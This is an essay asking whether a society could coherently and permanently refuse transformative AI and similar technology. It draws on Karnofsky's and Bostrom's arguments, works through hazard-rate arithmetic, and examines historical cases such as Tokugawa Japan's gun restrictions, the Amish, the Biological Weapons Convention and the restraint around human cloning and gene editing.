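# Whether a stable society that avoids transformative technology is a coherent long-run future

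## What would it mean to avoid transformative technology?

A transformative technology is one that changes the human condition at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The agricultural revolution began about ten thousand years ago and turned hunter-gatherers into settled farmers. The industrial revolution began in eighteenth-century Britain, moved production into factories and started economic growth that has continued since. Many people expect artificial intelligence to cause a third change of that size, and some of them would rather it didn't. They hope that by not building certain technologies, humanity could live well for a very long time with roughly the bodies, minds and ways of life it has now.

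It is hard to say whether a stable society that avoids transformative technology is possible without first specifying what it would give up and what "stable" means. People who argue about this often have different things in mind.

### How large a change counts

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who introduced it in May 2016 as his own group's term while working on grants for the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as great as the one that farming or industry brought about. Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

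- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as a very advanced form of surveillance or as autonomous weapons.

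He put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He avoided the older terms "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) and "superintelligence" (an intellect far beyond ours in nearly every domain) because AI could transform the world without being either. It could do so by being very good at a few things that matter, such as research. So a society that wants to avoid transformative AI would have to do more than refuse to build a humanlike machine.

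The bar is still high. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant something much larger than the usual talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that people were using the word too loosely, and splits it into three grades. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI shifts the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, and only this grade matches Karnofsky's rough definition. A society could therefore refuse everything transformative in his sense and still welcome an invention as big as electricity.

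Nobody can be sure in advance which grade of transformation a technology will cause. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three grades by potential for this reason, and they point out that no single technology clearly caused either revolution. Each came from a cluster of technologies together with other changes in society, so someone in 1750 could not have prevented the industrial revolution by banning one machine. AI may be different, because it is an underlying method that yields a cluster of technologies (language processing, computer vision, robotic learning). A society that wanted to avoid them would have a clearer target, but if it permitted the method for one purpose, it would have most of what it needed for the others.

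All three grades involve "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. Electricity is an example. Trying to get rid of it now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale, because health care and trade depend on it.

### AI in December 2026

AI systems now work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks to reach a given goal, alone or in large teams. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. More than a billion people use AI. It has so far changed human life less than the industrial revolution did, but Karnofsky's first description is about scientific research, and AI now does some of that research.

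Avoiding transformative AI therefore means deciding what to do with AI systems that already exist. A society could freeze AI by keeping its current systems and training nothing stronger. But if those systems can do research, people can still use them to develop new technology, so the society might also have to restrict what they are used for. Alternatively, it could withdraw AI from use. How disruptive that would be depends on how much people have come to rely on it. People probably do not yet rely on AI as much as they rely on electricity, but their reliance grows each year as use spreads, so a withdrawal that looks bearable in 2026 may not look bearable in 2036.

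### Four futures under one name

In the simplest version of this future, nobody decides to avoid transformative technology. Progress stops because the remaining inventions are too hard or research is no longer worth its cost, and technological capability levels off below the point where the human condition would fundamentally change. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls any permanent levelling-off of this kind a plateau, whatever the cause, and thinks it unlikely.

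People have long disagreed about whether AI progress could run out in this way. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the two sides into "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. They argue that the two camps disagree less about technical facts than about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and how technology develops over the long term. If the skeptics are right, a society needs no policy to remain without transformative AI. Events since the paper appeared in January 2025 count against predictions that AI would stall early, but they do not show that it will never level off.

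In another version, people give up technological progress altogether. This is usually called relinquishment, a permanent decision not to develop a technology that one could develop. Total relinquishment draws a fairly clear line, since nobody has to judge which inventions are dangerous, but it also means giving up all future vaccines and better crops.

Most people who have argued for relinquishment would give up only a few technologies and let the rest advance. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this case about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology in *Wired* magazine in 2000. An article on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy quotes his proposal "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" and notes that he cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise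 and Peril*, replied that these developments are inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Joy's precedent of giving up biological weapons is real, but it is a fairly easy case, because households did not depend on those weapons and giving them up did not mean giving up medicine. Another worry about selective relinquishment is that progress in the permitted fields keeps making the forbidden technology cheaper to build, which increases the temptation to build it.

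The last kind of avoidance is a moratorium, a halt meant to end once stated conditions are met, such as convincing evidence that a technology is safe. Someone can support a moratorium on advanced AI and also believe that never building it would be a terrible loss. A moratorium is a long-run future only if its conditions are never met, and it then amounts to relinquishment that nobody chose.

It helps to set these versions against a broader map. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, distinguish four types of path:

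| Trajectory | What happens to civilization |
|---|---|
| Status quo | It persists into the distant future in a state broadly similar to the present one |
| Catastrophe | One or more events do it significant harm |
| Technological transformation | Radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course |
| Astronomical | It expands beyond Earth into the accessible parts of the cosmos |

Exhausted progress and total relinquishment are both status quo trajectories if nothing goes wrong. A moratorium also starts as one, but becomes a technological transformation trajectory if it ends as planned. Selective relinquishment is harder to classify. A society that bans advanced AI but keeps improving its rockets might settle other planets, which would put it on an astronomical trajectory unless settling other planets itself counts as a technological transformation.

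Baum and colleagues find that status quo trajectories appear unlikely to last into the distant future, "especially in light of long-term astronomical processes". No society on Earth can outlast the planet's habitability, but this is hardly an objection to the possibility of one lasting a very long time. Bostrom gives one hundred thousand years as an example of a horizon that is very long but not astronomically long, and over such a period the slow ageing of the Sun matters much less than what people do.

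### Two senses of stability

One could call something stable because it stays the same when nothing disturbs it, or because it recovers when something does. A house of cards in a locked room may stand for a year without moving. People mow and trample a lawn, and it goes brown in a dry August, but it grows back the next spring.

The house of cards has constancy. *Resilience as a Unifying Concept* takes this word from Hansson and Helgesson, who use it for the plain historical fact that something has not changed. Constancy tells us nothing about what would happen if somebody opened a window. What the lawn has is closer to resilience, as the ecologist C. S. Holling used the word. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, defined resilience as the ability of a system to absorb disturbance and still keep the same relationships between its parts. He reserved "stability"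 for a quick return to equilibrium with little fluctuation. (Other writers assign the words differently. Hansson and Helgesson use "resilience" for the return to an original state, which is nearly what Holling meant by stability.)

Holling's main point was that a system can have one of the two properties without the other. His best example is the spruce budworm, an insect that has had six outbreaks in the forests of eastern Canada since the early 1700s and is very rare between them. In the quiet periods, balsam fir gradually crowds out spruce and birch. Then, if several unusually dry years arrive while the forest is full of mature fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its enemies can eat it and kills the fir over large areas, until it runs short of food and its numbers collapse. Spruce and birch recover, young fir grows back, and the cycle starts again, so the wild swings in numbers are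 what keep all the species in the forest.

Holling also cited thirty years of Canadian survey data on forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated more than those in milder regions but coped better with extremes. He used evidence like this to warn managers that trying to hold something steady, such as the yearly catch from a fishery, might raise the chance of losing it completely.

Fish and insects do not pass laws or invent things, so none of this can prove anything about societies, but the same distinction applies to them. A constant society would keep the same tools, customs and institutions century after century. Critics who picture a frozen world are attacking this kind of society. A resilient society could go through wars, new religions, changes of government and many minor inventions, and still have no transformative technology. It is far easier to imagine a resilient society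 lasting, and it is also more attractive.

A resilient society might recover from a famine or a civil war, but if transformative change is practically irreversible, it cannot recover from a single lapse in its refusal of transformative technology. Holling describes a small crater lake in Italy that kept the same low productivity while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. About 171 BC the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the lake changed to a different condition. *Resilience as a Unifying Concept* distinguishes returning to a reference state after a disturbance from maintaining some property during it. A society that avoids transformative technology can rely on recovering afterward in almost everything, but it has to maintain its refusal during every disturbance.

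### Four tests of coherence

A description of a future can be free of contradiction even if no one could live in that future. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright faced a similar problem with alternatives to capitalism. In *Compass Points* (2006), he judged them by desirability, viability and achievability, and noted that not everything desirable is viable and not everything viable is achievable. Three of the four tests below closely resemble his.

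1. **The description is consistent.** No part of it may contradict another. Suppose the society enforces its refusal with AI surveillance so powerful that it remakes human life. Then it has built something that meets Karnofsky's third description, and has not avoided transformative AI at all. Bostrom raises a difficulty of this kind.
2. **People can reach it from today.** The starting point is the world of 2026, with its rival states and companies and its billion users. Beliefs are part of that starting point. Fisher and Severini argue that the conviction that AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first, and Wright makes the general point that what a society can achieve depends partly on what its members think possible. An answer of "no" to this test is therefore less fixed than a limit in physics.
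3. **It does not produce the forces that undo it.** This is Wright's viability. His example is central planning, which socialists adopted to improve people's lot and which defeated its own purpose through consequences they had not intended. A society without transformative technology might do the same if, say, its restrictions bred a class of people with both the skill and the motive to break them.
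4. **Its members can accept it.** Wright's desirability is about principles of justice. Acceptance is about the people who live there, including the great majority who were born long after the decision and never had a say in it. Obedience out of fear would not be enough.

The four versions have different weaknesses. If progress runs out on its own, no enforcement is needed, but nobody can choose that outcome. Total relinquishment is easy to describe but places the heaviest demands on the people who live under it. Selective relinquishment is less demanding, but it depends on maintaining a line between permitted and forbidden technologies while the permitted ones advance. A moratorium is probably the easiest to start, since people who disagree about the distant future can still agree on a pause. For the same reason, it offers the least assurance about how long the result would last.

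## Why is a permanent halt thought unlikely?

People might manage to start a halt and still fail to keep it going. Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks a permanent halt unlikely in any version. He gets there by sorting humanity's long-run prospects into four families of scenario:

- Extinction: humanity dies out and nothing continues it.
- Recurrent collapse: global civilization falls and people rebuild it, over and over.
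- Plateau: technological capability levels off for good before it fundamentally changes the human condition.
- Posthumanity: the human condition changes radically.

The line between the last two depends on what "posthuman" means. Bostrom uses the word for any condition with at least one of these features:

- There are more than a trillion people.
- Life expectancy is above 500 years.
- A large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum.
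- Most people, most of the time, have near-complete control over what their senses take in.
- Psychological suffering is rare.
- Something else has changed by as much as any of the above.

Bostrom admits that his list is vague and arbitrary. It also requires more change than "transformative technology" does. By his figures, the human population grew from about 5 million at the start of farming to about 200 million by the year 1, a fortyfold rise. A trillion people would be about 150 times the 6.6 billion alive when he wrote. A society could probably go through another industrial revolution and still be on Bostrom's plateau, so avoiding transformative technology allows less change than his plateau does. If he is right that a plateau is unlikely, a future without transformative technology is even less likely.

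A plateau could begin near today's level of technology or only after much more growth. Bostrom calls an early plateau implausible because humanity would have to reach its final condition just when it was changing fastest. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100. A later plateau avoids this problem, but something would still have to stop progress before it led to transformative technology.

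### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom expects progress to go too far because of what he calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

People often loosen Bostrom's wording in ways that change its meaning. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, leaves out "effectively" and "important basic". Without "effectively", a handful of hobbyists would meet the condition. Without "important basic", the conjecture would cover every possible gadget, but Bostrom means large abilities such as controlling how bodies age. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

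Research has been compared to pouring sand into a box. Where someone pours determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. On this view, neglected technologies eventually arrive because researchers find an indirect route to the same capability, or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route easy enough to need little effort.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that it stays out of reach however long people try. Or people might be able to develop a technology and continue research in general, yet never develop that one. Selective relinquishment is possible only if the conjecture fails in this second way. Total relinquishment is compatible with the conjecture, which applies only if research continues. So if the conjecture is true, it rules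 out selective relinquishment, which most advocates want, and leaves only total relinquishment.

Bostrom presents the conjecture as plausible but does not try to prove it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give some historical evidence for a stronger view, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, though separated for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The three write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay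 ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

Their examples are good evidence that an invention seldom depends on one inventor, but much weaker evidence about bans, since nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. The essay also includes cases of failed restrictions, and treats the absence of human cloning as too recent to count against its thesis. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that total technological determinism is wrong and that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. That may well be true, but it is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture. He agrees that funding can change which capabilities come first, but doubts that it can keep one away for ever.

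### What could stop progress

Bostrom considers three explanations for a plateau. The simplest is that the laws of physics forbid a posthuman condition. He rejects this because known physics appears to permit such conditions and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technologies that would produce them. He cites mostly enthusiasts here, including Kurzweil and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, but his conclusion depends little on their work. Any one item on his list is enough to make a condition posthuman, so physics would have to forbid all of them. For example, a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average, and it is hard to see which law of physics that would break.

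Another explanation is that the posthuman condition is possible but too difficult to reach. Bostrom replies that a long series of feasible steps only takes a long time. Difficulty would cause a permanent plateau only if nobody could take the steps separately. His example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers could not build by trial and error or test part by part. The sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that safety mechanisms often backfire, because the complexity they add creates new ways to fail, is one argument that such barriers exist. But a permanent halt would require a barrier on every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, which Bostrom finds unlikely.

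This reply works against the objection that further progress is impossible, but is weaker against the objection that it becomes too expensive. Fisher and Severini cite work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity in the United States may be halving about every 13 years. If that continued for a century, the same research effort would yield about 200 times less, and people might stop funding research even if every remaining step were feasible. Bostrom's "given enough time" therefore depends on someone funding research throughout. However, the trend comes from a period in which people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do some of it and could supply far more research effort than a human population can, so an economy that keeps using them is less likely to stall for this reason.

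The remaining explanation for a permanent halt is that humanity "decides" to stop. Bostrom puts the word in quotation marks because the halt need not be deliberate. Institutions or attitudes might block further development as a side effect of something else. He does not rule this out, but he thinks anyone who proposes it must overcome four difficulties.

### Four difficulties for a refusal

A permanent halt would require enough people to become unwilling to continue, but research and innovation look to Nick Bostrom like an inexorable process. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he calls the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle" because he sees no prospect of people stopping. Many fields, from neuroscience to hardware design, contribute to machine intelligence, and people all over the world have strong incentives to make small advances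 in each. He was slightly less sure in a November 2023 interview with UnHerd. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, he thought there was now some chance, though not a large one, that humanity would overshoot and never build artificial general intelligence.

A permanent halt has to be global, leaving no country or underground movement able to carry on the research. A country that refuses alone may stop its own research, but other countries will still transform the world it lives in.

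For a halt to be permanent, no later generation can overturn the policy, even over tens of thousands of years. Later generations will not have lived through whatever persuaded their ancestors, and they may have new reasons to want the technology.

Whatever creates the will to halt, spreads it worldwide and preserves it must not itself bring about a posthuman condition. Bostrom's examples of methods that might do this are mind-control technology that changes what people want and a global surveillance system that keeps humanity on a predetermined path. A society that used either might no longer be living a recognisably human life.

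Bostrom raises this last difficulty as a question, and it is less decisive than it looks. Surveillance would not by itself give anyone a 500-year life or a superhuman mind. It could count as posthuman only under the final item on his list, which covers any change of comparable size, and how much surveillance would qualify is a matter of judgement. Karnofsky's definition is stricter here because it names surveillance. A society that used ordinary inspectors to enforce its refusal might avoid meeting either definition, if inspectors were enough.

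### The arithmetic of lasting

The difficulty of making a halt permanent can be estimated with a simple calculation. Suppose a halt has probability p of failing in any given century, where failing means a lapse that leads to transformation. A secret laboratory that the police find and close does not count. To last n centuries, the halt must survive each one, so if p stays the same, its probability of lasting that long is (1 − p)^n.

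| Chance of failure per century | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 35% | about 3 in 100,000 | practically zero |

A policy with a 99% chance of surviving each century would be very secure by the standards of ordinary politics, but it would probably fail within 10,000 years. For a policy to have an even chance of lasting 100,000 years, its risk of failure would have to be about 0.07% per century, or roughly one in 1,400.

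Such a low p is harder to achieve because the refusal must be global. If each of 200 states independently had only a 0.1% chance per century of breaking the refusal, the chance that at least one would break it in a given century would be about 18%. Real states are not independent, since they might restrain each other, or one state's preparations might frighten the rest into racing.

If the chance that a halt fails in each period is constant and above zero, the halt is certain to fail eventually. But that chance need not be constant. Bostrom makes this point about recurrent collapse, which he says must end at some time unless the chance of its ending in each period "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate". He regards plateaus as similar.

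Suppose the chance that the refusal fails is 1/4 in the first century, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on through the squares. The chance that it is still in place is 3/4 after one century, 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 after two, and 2/3 × 15/16 = 5/8 after three. After n centuries it is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which approaches 1/2 as n grows, so the refusal has an even chance of lasting forever.

A refusal can have a real chance of lasting for ever only if its total hazard over all future centuries is finite, so a falling hazard is not enough. If the chances of failure in successive centuries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the refusal survives n centuries with probability 1/(n + 1), which is about 1% after 10,000 years and shrinks towards zero. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, whereas the hazards in the squares example add up to about 0.64.

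This might happen, for example, because customs harden with age and people forget skills that nobody practises. There is also a statistical reason to expect better odds than a single fixed p suggests. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) studies the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. He shows that this can happen even when the hazard rate is constant, as long as it is unknown.

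Suppose a society's refusal of transformative technology has a constant chance of ending each century, and that this chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10%. At the average rate of 5%, the refusal would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Averaging the chance of survival over all the possible rates instead gives about 10%, mostly because of the very low rates. If the refusal did last that long, observers would have good evidence that the rate had been low all along, but the refusal would be just as likely to end in the next century as it was in the first.

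This makes a long halt more likely, but a permanent one remains unlikely. In the same example, the chance of lasting 100,000 years is about 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. The effect also requires that the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. Ord shows that if the hazard has a minimum above zero, the odds eventually worsen as quickly as they do with a fixed p. A minimum seems likely for a human society, since any generation may include people who badly want what the forbidden technology offers.

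The hazard could also rise, as it might under selective relinquishment if the forbidden technology keeps getting cheaper to build. Ord finds that the advantage from not knowing the rate survives if the hazard grows as a power of time, but disappears if it grows exponentially. Total relinquishment would not face exponential growth in the hazard, but a ban on a technology that depends on computing could, unless it also covered microchips, whose performance grew exponentially for decades.

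Bostrom concedes that a plateau has "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse. Endless collapse and recovery needs a delicate balance, in which whatever destroys civilization does so every time but never kills everyone, whereas a plateau can be completely static. A very stable political system might choose to preserve the status quo, which could push p down century after century. This system is his best candidate for making a refusal permanent, but it relies on greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control, and he also gives it as an example of something that might end the human condition it was meant to protect.

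### Whether progress continues by default

Bostrom expects technological development to continue unless something stops it, which is one reason to think a permanent halt unlikely. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, question how anyone could know that. They class Bostrom as a "weak" transformationalist, someone who thinks a radical transformation is likely but not guaranteed. They read his view as depending on current trends in technology continuing indefinitely and on superintelligence being feasible.

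Trends are hard to forecast from because the forecaster has to choose which ones to follow and what curve to fit to them. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal extraction doubled to predict that progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil forecast exponential progress using data that came largely from Theodore Modis, who thinks that such growth follows an S-curve and levels off. But Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, and in the United States it has reached about 92%.

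This criticism applies to the completion conjecture's condition that development efforts do not effectively cease, and to the "inexorable process" that Bostrom says a refusal must overcome. It also weakens his case against a plateau at today's level, which relies partly on extrapolating economic growth. It does not affect the hazard arithmetic or make a refusal easier to extend worldwide.

Even where this objection applies, it weakens Bostrom's argument only to a limited extent. Bostrom does not need progress to be exponential, and he criticises Kurzweil for relying on a few fast-growing fields. Slow progress would also lead to a posthuman condition if it continued for long enough. Fisher and Severini describe a possible stagnant world where obstacles to innovation arise faster than new ideas can remove them, but add that the stagnation need not be permanent. They give good reasons to be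 less confident that progress will continue, but no particular reason to expect it to stop for good.

Their argument matters most for the problem of finding the will to refuse. If belief in inevitability fuels the race to build AI, that belief is one obstacle to refusal, and governments do sometimes change their minds. A government that stopped believing in inevitability would have one less reason to race, although the prospect of economic and military advantage would still tempt it.

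## Has any society refused a useful technology for long?

Bostrom's argument and the arithmetic of hazard rates don't establish how often refusals fail. The only direct evidence comes from refusals people have tried. Some of the famous ones fell short of a refusal, so it matters what people gave up, who made them do it, what they lost as a result and how it ended.

### Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. According to Japan's land and transport ministry, the island's lord bought two and told a sword maker to copy them. Guns then played an important part in the civil wars that ended with the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 until the late 1860s. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after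 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. The story appealed to people who hoped for nuclear disarmament. The Nippon Foundation has published a passage recommending Japan's "historical experiment" as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

Historians of Japan mostly reject Perrin's account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence that villagers owned guns throughout the period and used them against boar, deer and other animals. In one mountain district, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. An order of 1588 required peasants to hand in all their weapons, but officials cared mainly about who could carry swords, which marked a man's rank. One lord confiscated 324 guns after the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, but his successor gave them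 back.

The shogunate did restrict the making of guns. According to *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post that weighs Perrin against his critics, gunmakers from 1607 had to move to a single town and clear every order with the government. A commissioner approved almost no orders except the shogun's own, and the shogun paid the makers to do nothing. About a century after the first muskets arrived, Dutch traders gave a shogun some more advanced flintlock pistols, but he took no interest. The warrior class never came to despise guns, however. Lauro's *Displaying Authority* (2012) finds that shoguns kept them in their arsenals and had attendants carry them at weddings, funerals and hunts as symbols of power. Gun production and technology declined but did not disappear.

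Scholars disagree about why Japan's gun industry declined. Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman think peace made guns irrelevant, whereas Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate shut the industry down to keep regional lords from arming themselves. If Lorge and Totman are right, the case is little evidence about whether a society can refuse a useful technology, since a country without wars had little use for better guns. If Astroth is right, the refusal was successful, but a dictatorship imposed it to protect itself.

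The restraint on shooting people is more impressive. Lords and peasants both had guns, but for most of two centuries they hardly ever used them on each other. Peasants who took guns to a protest fired them as signals. Enomoto attributes this partly to fear, since under an ordinance of 1610, everyone in a village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water could be killed. But lords also believed they would lose their legitimacy if they fired on their own people, and villages policed themselves. One village took a gun away from a man it considered selfish and gave it to someone more trustworthy. These controls weakened in the nineteenth century, as the number of landless people grew and some became outlaws with illegal guns.

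Japan's refusal of foreign contact went much further than its gun policy. After 1639, only the Dutch and Chinese could trade with Japan, and only under tight restrictions at Nagasaki (*Commodore Perry sails into Tokyo Bay*, 2010). This kept out most of what Europeans were inventing, though some Japanese scholars followed European science through Dutch books.

The country had almost no war for over two centuries, but peasants often rebelled. The Japan Times' *Why didn't Japan have a revolution like France's?* (2013) gives two counts of peasant uprisings under the shogunate, 2,967 and 6,889, depending on how violent an incident must be to count. That is about 11 to 26 a year. Many followed famines. EBSCO's *Tenmei Famine* estimates that the famine of the 1780s killed about 130,000 people (other estimates are several times higher) and describes the shogunate's relief as inadequate. Four poor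 harvests in a row between 1833 and 1837 led to uprisings that, according to the University of Pittsburgh, were more numerous and more serious than any before.

The closed ports can't fairly be blamed for all of this, since countries that traded freely had famines too, and nobody knows how many lives foreign grain would have saved. *Famines and the Changing Tempo of Population Change* (Saito, 2002) finds that Tokugawa famines were not very frequent and had only a modest direct effect on the population. It also finds that they explain much of the change in population growth between the eighteenth century and the mid-nineteenth, because birth rates were too low to make up the losses quickly.

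Foreign pressure ended Japan's restrictions on guns. The United States wanted a new market and ports where its ships could take on coal and supplies, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Commodore Perry and the Opening of Japan*. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in July 1853, and Japanese officials accepted his letters under threat of attack. He returned with nine ships the next March and secured a treaty. By then the shogunate was urging the regional lords to make guns, after two centuries of keeping guns from them, but it had no money and the gunmaking industry had withered.

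A worldwide refusal would face no outside power like the one that sent Perry to Japan. Japan's experience is therefore strong evidence that one country cannot refuse alone forever, but much weaker evidence about a refusal shared by every country. Nobody can tell how long Japan would have stayed closed if foreigners had left it alone. The uprisings were getting worse and the government was close to bankruptcy, but it had survived bad decades before.

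### The Amish

The Amish refuse technology on a much smaller scale and without police to enforce the refusal. They are Christians of mainly Swiss and German descent whose ancestors began settling in North America in the eighteenth century, and more than 400,000 live there now. They have no central authority. Each congregation, usually 20 to 40 families, keeps its own *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules about dress, conduct and tools.

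A decision about a new device often begins when somebody starts using it. If other members object, the ministers may ask the owner to put it away, or the congregation may wait to see how it affects family life and relations between neighbours. Twice a year, before communion, the members meet to review the rules, and each must say whether they agree. A serious disagreement can delay communion until they settle it.

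The resulting rules look odd to outsiders because they govern how machines are used more than which machines are allowed. Many congregations forbid a telephone in the house, where it would interrupt meals and replace visits, but allow one in a shed that several families share. Members may not own a car but may pay a neighbour to drive them. A farmer may run a diesel engine at the barn and still plough with horses. Applying these rules takes continual judgement, and congregations often disagree. Some have split over a single device, and many have relaxed their rules over the years, so in Holling's terms the Amish are more resilient than constant.

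Most of the refusals are also more recent than people assume. Amish farms looked much like their neighbours' until the telephone, the car and the electricity grid arrived. Congregations rejected these one by one in the early twentieth century, so the Amish have refused modern technology for about a hundred years.

People raised Amish join the church by choosing baptism, usually around age 20. In *The Amish* (2013), Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt estimate that about 85% do so, and strict groups tend to keep more of their children than lenient ones. This is a high rate for a way of life that forbids so much, but leaving is hard. Amish children finish school at about fourteen, which closes most professions to them, and anyone who breaks with the church after baptism can expect to be shunned by family and friends. If couples only replaced themselves, a rate of 85% would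 still shrink the community to about a fifth of its size after ten generations, but Amish families are large enough to more than offset this loss.

The Amish could not live as they do without the society around them. They are pacifists, and other people's armies and police protect them. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They go to ordinary hospitals. They sell furniture and food to outsiders, many work for non-Amish employers, and the engines, batteries and solar panels that their rules permit come from factories that no Amish community could run. A dissatisfied member can move to the next town. An entirely Amish society would have to defend itself and make its own antibiotics, and people who wanted to leave would have nowhere to go.

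### Biological weapons, embryos and mirror bacteria

Unlike the Japanese and Amish examples, several modern refusals cover most of the world. The oldest concerns biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling. Nearly every state has joined, but the convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add verification collapsed in 2001.

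The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

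The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale for nearly twenty years, and other states could not prove it. The norm against these weapons survived, and no government today admits to having them or defends having them. But they are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that uses them, and the states best able to build them already had nuclear weapons. Since the ban was broken this badly even for weapons of such doubtful value, it is not a reassuring precedent for a technology that offers wealth as well as military power.

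Human cloning is a clearer example of lasting refusal. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Dozens of countries prohibit cloning people, although the United States has no federal ban and the 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning is not binding. In the roughly thirty years since Dolly, no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. But societies have given up very little by refusing, because most cloned animal embryos die, few people want a genetic copy of themselves, and infertile couples usually have better options.

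Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit, is more tempting because it might prevent inherited disease. Restraint has already failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The work had required only a small team and equipment that many laboratories own.

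Since then the pressure has become commercial. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. It said it would not try to start a pregnancy unless the research supported doing so. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, launched the same year with similar aims. Congress has blocked the US drug regulator from considering such trials since 2015, but the ban is a clause in spending bills that Congress has to keep renewing. Also in 2025, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Researchers could keep improving the method during a moratorium, using animals and embryos that nobody implants, so the temptation to use it might be much greater when the moratorium expired.

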